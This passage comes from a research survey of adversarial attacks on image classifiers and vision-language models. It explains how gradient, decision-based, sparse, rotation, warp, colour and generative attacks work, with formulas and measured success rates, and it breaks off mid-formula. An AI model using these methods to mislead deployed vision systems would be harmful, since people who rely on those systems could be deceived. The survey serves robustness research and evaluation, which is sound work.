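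An L∞ change of 0.004 shifts each pixel by at most one brightness level. Carlini and Wagner report that they can obtain any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change nobody could see. Their averages fully support this only when any wrong label will do. A randomly chosen target label took a change of about one and a half levels, and the hardest target took about two and a half. Even these changes are several times smaller than the customary budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. Carlini and Wagner judged visibility by their own inspection and found no altered CIFAR-10 image distinguishable from its original. Some altered digits were distinguishable, most clearly a 7 changed so that the network classified it as a 6.

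Carlini and Wagner's attack became known for defeating defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation masked the gradients by inflating the network's raw scores. The attack's loss uses those scores directly, and it succeeded on every image. Distillation did make the required changes somewhat larger, raising the average L2 distance for random targets on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60.

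### Faster searches, and one without gradients

Most of the computation in Carlini and Wagner's attack goes into trying one value of c after another. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) avoided this in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* by using the gradient only to choose the direction of the change and controlling its size separately. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021) applies a similar idea to all four norms. According to *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), FMN keeps track of the smallest successful change so far, shrinks the permitted radius towards that size after a success, and expands the radius after a failure. A single run of several hundred steps can therefore replace the whole search over c.

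All of these attacks need gradients. The Boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2018), needs only the network's final label. It works backwards, starting from an image that the network already gets wrong, such as random noise or a photograph of something else. It then repeats two moves:

1. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original image about the same.
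2. Take a small step towards the original.

If the network still misclassifies the new image, the attack keeps it; otherwise it tries again. The image gradually becomes more like the original while staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Masked gradients can't mislead this search, but it needs many queries. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) describes the choice at the time as between gradient attacks that were "fast but brittle" and score- or decision-based attacks that were fairly reliable but slow.

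### Changing only a few pixels

Sparse attacks minimise the number of pixels changed without limiting the size of each change. The saliency-map attack of Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, works on handwritten digits. For every pair of pixels, it computes how much brightening both would raise the target label's score and how much it would lower the other scores combined. It turns the pair with the largest product of these two effects fully white, then recomputes and repeats until the label changes or it reaches its limit of 14.5% of the pixels. Pairs work better than single pixels because one pixel can make up for a small flaw in the other.

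Papernot and colleagues tried to make a network misclassify each of 30,000 digit images as each of the nine other digits. They succeeded in 97.1% of cases, changing 32 of the 784 pixels on average. They write that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but they asked people which digit they saw, not whether they noticed anything odd. The result supports the weaker claim that people still see the original digit.

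Searching all pairs of pixels is impractical for large photographs because it would take about 2³⁶ operations per step. Carlini and Wagner instead start by letting their L2 attack change every pixel, then freeze the pixel that contributes least and repeat until the attack fails. On MNIST, this method changed 16 pixels on average for a random target, compared with 56 for the saliency-map attack. They describe the altered digits as visually noticeable.

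The one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai makes the smallest possible change in L0. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* that it works only for some images and some target labels. The changed pixel can also be easy to see, for example when it is a bright dot on the plain background of a 32×32 picture.

### AttackBench: which search comes closest?

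Papers that introduce new attacks usually report that they beat older ones, but each paper tests under its own conditions. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks under the same conditions. It used code from six public libraries and from the original authors, kept the default settings where possible, and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, most of them defended. The benchmark also included attacks designed for a fixed perturbation size, adding a search for the smallest size at which they succeeded.

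Nobody knows the true smallest change for these networks, so Cinà and colleagues used the smallest that any attack had found for each image. They then drew a curve for each attack, showing the network's accuracy as the budget grows. A better attack has less area under its curve. The score compares this area with that of the best-known results:

score = (A − area for this attack) / (A − area for the best-known results)

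Here A is the network's ordinary accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the best-known results bring accuracy to zero. Suppose that accuracy is 90% and that budget is 2, so that A = 1.8. If the best-known results leave an area of 0.6 and an attack leaves 0.9, the attack scores 0.9/1.2, or 75%. The final ranking averages the scores over networks. These are the two leading attacks in each norm on CIFAR-10:

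| Norm | First | Score | Second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | FMN | 85.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | Auto-PGD | 90.9% |
| L2 | DDN (Rony and colleagues) | 92.9% | Auto-PGD | 92.9% |
| L∞ | Auto-PGD, targeted version | 97.6% | Auto-PGD | 97.5% |

σ-zero and PDPGD are both gradient attacks on the smallest-change problem. Auto-PGD, the fixed-budget attack at the heart of AutoAttack, does almost as well or better in three norms, which suggests that the division between the two problems matters less in practice than the quality of the search. Nearly all the leading attacks separate the gradient's direction from the length of the step, and none of the winners keeps its step size fixed.

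DeepFool ranks near the bottom, with L2 scores of 41% and 32% in two libraries. It usually finds a misclassified image, but often one much further from the original than the nearest. The Carlini–Wagner attack also does poorly in L∞, but the limit of 2,000 passes put it at a disadvantage, because its search was designed for many thousands of steps.

Implementation mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. Auto-PGD in L1 scored about 91% in its original code but 26% in the ART library, where the default of five restarts used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller budgets. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that stopped some attacks from running at all. The ranking therefore applies to particular implementations at particular settings, and a score of 100% would mean only that no other attack tested did better.

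No attack reached 100%, so combining them should help. Scionis and colleagues built combinations of smallest-change attacks using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, the combinations came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best-known results on all 13 networks in L1, on 12 in L2 and on 10 in L∞. One run also gives the accuracy at every budget, and the ranking of defences depended heavily on the budget. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the L2 budget varied.

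### Distances modelled on perception

Even a perfect search finds only the smallest change according to the measure it is given. One way to bring that measure closer to what people see is to give movement little weight. The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as a quantity of material and measures how much of it must move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. The sideways shift of one-pixel stripes, which is large in every Lp norm, moves each unit of brightness by only one pixel. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) used this distance to build an attack that reduced the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to 3% by moving the equivalent of a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel.

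The distance measure can also be corrected for colour, since equal steps in red, green and blue values are not equally visible. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) replace the L2 norm in Carlini and Wagner's attack with CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look. The search can then make large numerical changes to colours where the eye is least sensitive.

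A third approach puts the change where people are unlikely to notice it. Göpfert and colleagues observed that repeated signed steps leave visible patterns in smooth areas such as a clear sky, while the same noise disappears in foliage or gravel. Their attack measures the variety of grey levels around each pixel, using the entropy

S = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of neighbouring pixels at each grey level. A uniform patch has an entropy of zero. The attack changes only pixels whose entropy exceeds a threshold. Those pixels have to change more to make up for the ones left alone, so the perturbation can be large in an Lp norm and still hard to see.

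To test this, they altered each of 80 ImageNet photographs twice, once with ordinary signed steps and once with the entropy method, until Inception v3 gave a chosen wrong label with 99% confidence. Each of 35 participants saw 240 pairs of images for five seconds a pair and said whether the two images were identical or different. A third of the pairs were identical, and the rest paired an original with one of its altered versions. On average, participants called the pairs identical less than half the time when the altered image came from ordinary signed steps and more than half the time when it came from the entropy method, a very large difference.

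In the last test by Göpfert and colleagues, participants called the entropy method's pairs identical significantly less often than they did truly identical pairs, so some of the changes were still visible. This contradicts the study's conclusion that people do not perceive the hidden changes as differences from the original. The study does show, at a demanding confidence level, that the method hides changes much better than ordinary signed steps do.

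The most general of these distances comes from a neural network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, built attacks limited by LPIPS. To compute it, one feeds both images to an image classifier and records the responses of its internal layers. After normalising them so that neither strong responses nor large layers dominate, one joins them into a long list φ(x). The distance is the ordinary L2 distance between the two lists:

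d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

This is harder to work with than a norm on pixels, because both the best small step and the projection back inside the limit need approximation. The stronger of the two attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues propose avoids the projection by adding a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner did:

maximise (highest wrong score − correct score) − λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it, and the attack adjusts λ until the image stays within the limit. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack reduced the accuracy of the most robust network studied to 2.4%.

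Whether those images count as imperceptible depends on how well LPIPS matches human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues tested how visible seven kinds of attack, including pixel noise, warps and recolouring, were at several strengths to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. LPIPS correlated well with visibility across all seven kinds. This is good evidence that LPIPS ranks attacks sensibly, which no Lp norm can do for warps and noise together. It is weaker evidence about single images because, as Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge, the threshold of visibility may vary from image to image. An attack that optimises against LPIPS is also likely to find images on which LPIPS is wrong.

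### Sound, where the model of the sense already exists

Attackers working with sound could use a model of hearing that audio engineers had already developed. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking, and formats such as MP3 use it to discard sounds that listeners won't notice. Attackers can compute a recording's masking threshold, the loudness below which an added sound is inaudible, for each frequency in each short stretch of time. Göpfert and colleagues found no image attack that directly took perception into account, but they report that Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues had done so for sound in 2018.

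Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, first find a small perturbation that makes a speech recogniser output a sentence of the attacker's choice. They then reshape the perturbation, penalising it only where its power at some frequency exceeds the masking threshold. The attack still produced the chosen sentence every time. Unlike a fixed pixel limit such as 8/255, this threshold is based on what a listener can hear at that moment in that recording.

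Measurement uncertainty can also limit the size of a change. *MiniFool* (2025), an attack on classifiers of physics data, compares each change with the uncertainty of the measurement, so a change counts as small if ordinary measurement error could explain it.

### The objection to Lp distances

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It is not necessary because a slight shift or rotation, like that of the one-pixel stripes, can produce a large Lp distance between images that look alike. It is not sufficient at the budgets researchers use, because people can overlook one change and plainly see another within the same budget. Göpfert and colleagues' smooth skies illustrate this second point. Laidlaw and colleagues cite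 the 2018 paper's study with observers as showing that Lp limits approximate perception poorly.

Even so, Lp limits are defensible as a testable minimum. A network that misclassifies an image after every pixel changes by one brightness level has failed on an image that nobody could distinguish from the original, whether or not L∞ describes human vision well. Lp limits are also easy to state, take little computation to optimise within, and are the same for every laboratory. Carlini and Wagner take roughly this position. They grant that no distance measure perfectly captures human judgements of similarity, leave the search for a better one to others, and use the norms under which earlier defences were claimed to be secure.

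The reply is more convincing when a network fails the test than when it passes. Laidlaw and colleagues ran five kinds of attack on a network trained to resist L∞ attacks, and it classified only 0.5% of images correctly under all five. The minimum is also a true minimum only while the budget stays below what people can see. The one-level changes that Carlini and Wagner found clearly meet this condition, but it is much less clear that budgets of 8/255 or 16/255 do.

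## Experiments with rotations, shifts and warps

Pixel budgets rule out most rotations and shifts, because moving a photograph by even one pixel can change many of its pixel values by far more than 16/255. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied how much damage an attacker can do with rotations and shifts alone.

### Rotating and shifting the whole picture

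Their attack has three parameters: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With positions measured from the centre of the image, a rotation matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ) turns each pixel, and the shift is then added. The pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

For example, a rotation of 30° with a shift of (3, −3) moves the pixel at (10, 0) to about (11.7, 2). Such positions usually fall between grid points, so the program blends the values of the four nearest pixels.

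Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction. That is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide. They searched this range in three ways:

- **Gradient search** starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the three parameters.
- **Grid search** tries five values for each shift and 31 angles, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings.
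- **Worst of k** tries k random settings and keeps the one on which the network does worst.

Only the gradient search needs access to the network's weights. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under each search.

| Images | No change | One random setting | Worst of 10 | Gradient search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
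| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts, and combining them reduced it further. On ImageNet, grid search reduced accuracy to 60% with shifts alone and 45% with rotations alone. Cropping did not cause the drop, since grid search still reduced ImageNet accuracy from 73.6% to 15.4% when Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested on images with a black border wide enough that nothing could leave the frame.

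### Why trying everything beats following the gradient

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps on the angle and shift did about as well as one random guess. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against these two settings and found many low peaks, so a search that climbs the nearest peak usually stops at a harmless setting. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but wide flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction.

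Pixel attacks have less of this difficulty because, as Mądry and colleagues found, the peaks that PGD reaches have similar losses. Pixel attackers also need a guided search, since trying just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would take 2³⁰⁷² attempts. An attacker with only three parameters to set can try every combination of values.

A network may misclassify a photograph at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one and then fail again as the angle increases. A grid search can therefore miss errors between the points it tests. Only a certificate, a proof that covers every setting in the range, can rule them out.

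### Training and voting against rotations

The obvious defence is to rotate and shift the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with worst-of-10 training, which tries ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

They also tried voting, in which the network labels several copies of the input, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common label. Voting uses the gap between random and worst-case transformations, since a new random transformation often undoes a carefully chosen one. The table gives accuracy under grid search, without and with voting.

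| Training | MNIST | MNIST, voting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, voting | ImageNet | ImageNet, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 18.8% | 2.8% | 7.9% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 95.3% | 58.9% | 69.7% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| Worst of 10 | 97.3% | 97.0% | 69.2% | 77.3% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

Random augmentation nearly solves the problem on MNIST. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack by less than two points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten. Worst-of-10 training did not reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. In their main ImageNet comparison, Engstrom and colleagues report 34% accuracy under attack for a network trained with random rotations of up to 40° and 56% for worst-of-10 training with voting. Most of that gain comes from the training rather than the voting. The best ImageNet network still lost about a quarter of its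 correct answers to a search of 775 settings.

### The smallest movement that works

Two years earlier, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, had looked for the smallest rotation, shift and rescaling that changes a network's answer. They needed a way to compare unlike movements, and L2 distance fails for large ones. Once a white shape on a black background has moved far enough not to overlap its old position, moving or turning it further barely changes the L2 distance. They therefore measured the distance travelled along a path of intermediate images:

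size = (length of the shortest path from x to the transformed image) / ‖x‖₂

The length is the sum of the small L2 changes along the way, so movements after the overlap has ended still count.

Manitest searches a grid of settings in order of this distance from the original image and stops at the first setting that changes the label. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) replaced the grid with gradient steps in a method called ManiFool. Each step computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, keeps only the part that a slight transformation of the image could produce, and transforms the image accordingly.

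Engstrom and colleagues doubted that a gradient method could get close to the true minimum in such a bumpy landscape. ManiFool, which is a gradient method, came fairly close on a small MNIST network. Its average distance for shifts alone was 1.68, against 1.54 for Manitest, and for shifts, rotations and rescaling together it was 1.26 against 1.25, in about a tenth of the time. Kanbak and colleagues made no such comparison on ImageNet, so their distances there may be too large.

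Training a network for one extra pass through CIFAR-10 with ManiFool's images raised the average distance needed to fool it from 1.13 to 1.78. Training with random transformations of similar size raised the distance to 1.55, and extra training on unaltered images resulted in 1.10.

### Warps

A warp lets each pixel move separately. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes this movement with a flow field, which gives every pixel a displacement (Δu, Δv). The altered image's value at (u, v) is the original's value at (u + Δu, v + Δv), calculated by blending the nearest pixels. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 200, a displacement of 0.3 pixels from the first towards the second gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. A warp can therefore change values greatly at an edge while leaving a plain blue sky, where ordinary pixel noise is easy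 to see, unchanged.

To find the flow, Xiao and colleagues minimise

L_adv + τ·L_flow

L_adv is the loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which falls as the network comes to favour the target label. L_flow penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently, and the constant τ sets its weight:

L_flow = Σ √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²), summed over neighbouring pixels p and q

On two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the attack produced the chosen wrong label for about 99% of images. L_flow compares the displacements of neighbouring pixels, so it measures distortion rather than distance. Shifting the whole picture by ten pixels would give an L_flow of zero.

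Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, adapted DeepFool to warps. Their method, ADef, takes the same repeated steps towards the decision boundary but computes a flow instead of a change in pixel values. The flow at each step is

τ = (correct score − wrong score)·D / ‖D‖²

Here τ is the flow, and D is the network's gradient at each pixel multiplied by the local slope of the image's brightness. The pixels move at edges because the slope is large there. ADef then smooths the flow so that neighbouring pixels move together.

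ADef fooled Inception v3 on 98.9% of the ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly, usually in about four steps. The largest pixel movement in each image averaged 0.6 pixels. The largest change in any pixel value averaged 0.20, or about 52/255, which is more than three times the largest limit customarily set on such changes. Heavier smoothing made the attack harder, and with the strongest smoothing tested, success fell to 67.5% and the largest movement rose to 1.2 pixels.

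*Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) set an explicit limit on how far a warp could move any pixel, so that different networks could be tested under the same conditions. The limit was 1% of the image width, or about 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Within it, 20 gradient steps reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1%. Gradients failed for rotations but work here, probably because a warp of a 32×32 image has 2,048 adjustable numbers instead of three, which makes the problem more like a pixel attack.

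### How visible the movements are

A 30° rotation is obvious next to the upright original, and Zhang and Wang describe the rotations and shifts in such attacks as typically large enough to notice. Engstrom and colleagues claim only that the transformed images are visually similar to the originals. A tilted photograph could still be unsuspicious, in Gilmer and colleagues' sense, when seen without the original.

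Most of the images in the experiment would not pass even that test, because the program filled the empty corners with black. This is invisible on an MNIST digit, which has a black background, but it leaves dark wedges around a photograph. The attack doesn't depend on these wedges, since grid search still reduced a standard network's accuracy to 5.4% in a separate CIFAR-10 test that filled the gaps by mirroring the picture.

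Smaller movements are more plausibly imperceptible, though researchers have mostly judged this by eye. Based on sample pictures, Fawzi and Frossard call the difference "hardly perceptible" for CIFAR-10 images that needed an average movement or less to fool the network. Kanbak and colleagues call the change imperceptible in a photograph of a horse that AlexNet classified as a basset hound. Alaifari and colleagues also judge their ImageNet warps by example, but they note that some warps gave digits features of the wrong class, such as a 4 whose top had begun to curve like a 9. If a warp goes far enough in that direction, the network's answer is no longer wrong.

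Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers ImageNet pictures beside their warped versions, each pair for two seconds, and asked which looked more realistic. In 2,740 judgements, the workers chose the warped picture 47% of the time, give or take about two points. Perfectly realistic warps would score 50%, so the workers slightly preferred the originals.

This is good evidence that the warps don't look suspicious at a glance, but weaker evidence that viewers can't tell the pictures apart, because someone can see a difference between two images and still find both realistic. Asking whether two pictures are identical, as Göpfert and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

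### Whether pixel training protects against movement

Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training on pixel changes gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. Under grid search, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 6.0% accuracy, against 2.8% for a standard one. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did worse than the standard one, with 1.2% accuracy against 26.0%. When they combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely separate.

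Warps fit this conclusion less well. The table gives Zhang and Wang's results on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 on pixel changes and 0.3 pixels on movement.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Warp | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes, multi-step | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Warps, multi-step | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Both, multi-step | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
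| Both, one-step | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

Training on pixel attacks raised accuracy under warps from 0.1% to 45.6%, and training on warps gave a little protection against pixel attacks. Zhang and Wang infer that the two attacks overlap, since a warp also works by changing pixel values. That overlap is probably larger for a movement of 0.3 pixels than for a 30° rotation, so the two findings can both be right. The effects of the attacks still roughly add up in their results. On the pixel-trained network, each attack alone lowers accuracy by about 40 points. If these losses simply added, both attacks together would leave accuracy at 4.8%, and the measured figure is 11.6%.

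The figures for the one-step network in the last row, which look by far the best, are probably too high. When Zhang and Wang ran the pixel attack for 100 steps instead of 20, the network's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. A longer joint attack would presumably also lower its 53.1% accuracy under that attack.

ADef's MNIST results contrast with those of Engstrom and colleagues. ADef fooled two networks trained on PGD examples on only 7% and 20% of digits, compared with 54% and 45% for copies trained on its own warps. The PGD-trained networks may have resisted partly because ADef's search, which follows gradients, missed warps that would have fooled them. On Engstrom and colleagues' pixel-trained MNIST network, gradient search left accuracy at 81%, while grid search reduced it to 1.2%.

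Xiao and colleagues report that their warps fool defended networks more often than pixel attacks do. Against a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, for example, the warps succeeded 49% of the time and the pixel attack 21%. But the pixel changes were limited to 8/255, while the warps were constrained only by a smoothness penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which attack would succeed more often if both were equally visible.

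### Vision transformers and vision-language models

These experiments used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and a shift changes what each patch contains. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) searched for the worst shift against the transformer XCiT-Small. Pixels that left one side of the image re-entered on the other. With whole-pixel shifts, ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%.

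Their remedy addresses aliasing, the distortion caused when a network reduces an image's resolution without first removing detail too fine for the coarser grid. The detail that remains then depends on how the image lines up with the grid. They filtered out the excess detail at each reduction and replaced the parts of the transformer that depend on absolute position. The redesigned network kept 81.3% under the worst whole-pixel shift and 81.1% when half-pixel shifts were also allowed, but needed more computation. An earlier method, built for whole-pixel shifts, kept 81.3% and 78.2% in the same two tests.

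It is harder to design a network that rotation doesn't affect. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) explains that transformers need a code for each patch's position, and that this code breaks the symmetry needed for exact robustness to rotation. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a simple classifier outlined objects using features from the vision transformer DINOv2. A 90-degree rotation cut its accuracy from 0.76 to 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap. People would notice a rotation this large but still recognise the objects.

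Vision-language models also change their answers when an image is shifted or rotated. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) found that a barely visible two-pixel shift of a butterfly photograph changed an open model's answer from "yes" to "no". They then tried eight sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels on 560 images with questions. At least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer on 19% of the images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's on 17%. Rotations of 30° in either direction changed their answers on 15% and 16%, respectively.

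These figures are not attack success rates, because Rosenfeld and colleagues counted any change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, and many of their questions depend on orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. But they tried only a handful of preset movements, and an attacker could search for worse ones. Both models are also well behind current ones. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a thesis, reports that fine-tuning Google's Gemma-3 on rotated images fully corrected the errors that rotation had caused in its descriptions. The thesis used a fixed set of rotations, an easier test than a search for the worst angle.

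Moving the camera changes an image in ways that no flat rotation or shift can reproduce, because it reveals some surfaces and hides others. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, generated such changes from single photographs, used them to mislead several vision-language models, and reproduced the effect with real objects. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which changes of camera position, with no attacker involved, cut the success rate of robot-control models from over 90% to below 30%.

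## Experiments that change colour, attributes or scene

Most semantic attacks do not limit how much pixel values change, so the attacker needs another reason to believe that people would still name the same object.

### Shifting every colour at once

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, took their reason from psychology. People name objects by shape more than by colour, so a picture should keep its label if its colours change and its shapes don't. They wrote the attacker's problem as

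find x′ such that Ω(x′) = Ω(x) and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where Ω stands for the human visual system. Nobody can compute Ω, so their attack keeps the brightness of every pixel fixed instead and assumes that this preserves the object.

The attack rewrites each pixel as a hue, a saturation and a value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1, saturation is colourfulness, and value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. The attacker adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation:

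H′ = (H + δ_H) mod 1

S′ = S + δ_S, clipped to the range 0 to 1

V′ = V

A hue shift of one third turns a red pixel, (200, 50, 50), into a green one, (50, 200, 50). This changes two of the three colour values by 150 levels each, more than nine times the usual limit of 16.

The attacker tries up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts and stops at the first error. The first attempt changes only the hue, and later attempts draw the saturation shift from a steadily wider range, because strongly bleached or oversaturated pictures look less natural. The search needs only the network's final label. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

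| Network | Unaltered images | Colour-shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network, trained on pixel attacks | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, trained on colour shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

A single random hue shift fooled the ordinary network on more than 14% of the images. Training on pixel attacks gave almost no protection, as Engstrom and colleagues had found for rotations. Training on random colour shifts helped a great deal, though Hosseini and Poovendran expect such a network to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

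The argument from shape suits CIFAR-10, whose classes include frogs, ships and trucks of any colour. It suits ImageNet less well, because ImageNet has separate classes for the red fox and the grey fox. The evidence that the objects stay recognisable is also weak, since it consists of Hosseini and Poovendran's own inspection of the pictures. A recognisable picture can still look unnatural, for example if it shows a person with green skin.

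### Sparing the colours people know

Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, tried to avoid green skin. Their attack first runs a segmentation network, which divides the picture into regions and names each one. It then treats four kinds of region with care, because people notice odd colours there:

- **People** keep their colours.
- **Vegetation** may take only greens and yellows.
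- **Sky and water** may take only greens and blues.

Everything else, such as a wall or a curtain, may take any colour. The attack changes only the colour channels of the Lab colour space, which keeps lightness separate. Like the hue shift, it tries random colours until the network makes a mistake. It scales the change by n/N on attempt n of N, so early attempts alter the picture only slightly.

ReColorAdv, the attack in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), applies one colour map to the whole image. Pixels that start with the same colour end with the same new colour, so a plain wall stays plain. No colour may move by more than a set amount, and a smoothness penalty like the one for Xiao and colleagues' warps makes similar colours move together. Laidlaw and Feizi aim for images that people can't distinguish from the originals, which is stricter than ColorFool's aim of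 natural colours. As *Natural Color Fool* (2022) explains, they work in CIELUV, a colour space designed so that equal steps look about equally large.

*Natural Color Fool* draws its colours from a library of realistic colour distributions and refines the choice with a surrogate model's gradient. Another attack, cAdv, interferes with a network that adds colour to black-and-white photographs. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), cAdv groups pixels by colour and changes the groups with the most variety.

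ColorFool appears to transfer less well because its colour changes are restrained. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the hue shift on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using four surrogates in turn. Both attacks fooled the surrogate on between 78% and 93% of the images. On other networks, the hue shift had an average success rate of 36% and ColorFool 20%. Both averages include the 7% of photographs that those networks misclassified without any attack. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues had reported that ColorFool transferred better than the hue shift. One likely reason for the lower figure is that ColorFool starts with small changes and stops as soon as the surrogate makes a mistake, so its images may lie only just across the surrogate's decision boundary.

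The hue shift transferred better, but it was one of the six semantic attacks that failed Fazlija and colleagues' test with human observers.

### Turning the controls of an image generator

A generative model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Some models also have a control for each of several attributes, such as hair colour or glasses. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) applied such a model to photographs of faces. They kept the generative model fixed and used the classifier's gradient with respect to the attribute controls to search for settings that changed the person's predicted gender. As with rotations, the attacker adjusts only a few numbers, but here each one controls a visible property of the face.

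*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes a method with finer adjustments. It makes an edited copy of a face with one attribute changed, then blends the generator's internal features for the original with those for the copy. The attacker chooses the blend separately at each position, which gives many more numbers to optimise than a single control does. (Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues use the same name for the hue shift, which is a different attack.)

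Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did without an original photograph. Their generator takes a latent code and a class, such as "3", and draws a picture of that class. The attacker searches for a code that meets three demands at once:

- The target network gives a chosen wrong label.
- An auxiliary classifier, trained together with the generator, still gives the intended class.
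- The code stays close to its random starting point.

The auxiliary classifier takes the place of a human observer during the search. Because it is also a neural network and can make mistakes, Song, Shu and colleagues had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk label the finished images. Naderi, Goli and Kasaei (2021), in *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres*, report that Poursaeed and colleagues made the same check on images from a newer generator, StyleGAN. The check matters because a generator's images can change class while still looking real. Hosseini and Poovendran object that this might happen in an earlier generative attack.

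### A diffusion attack, step by step

Most recent generative attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, a program mixes an encoded picture z₀ with random noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

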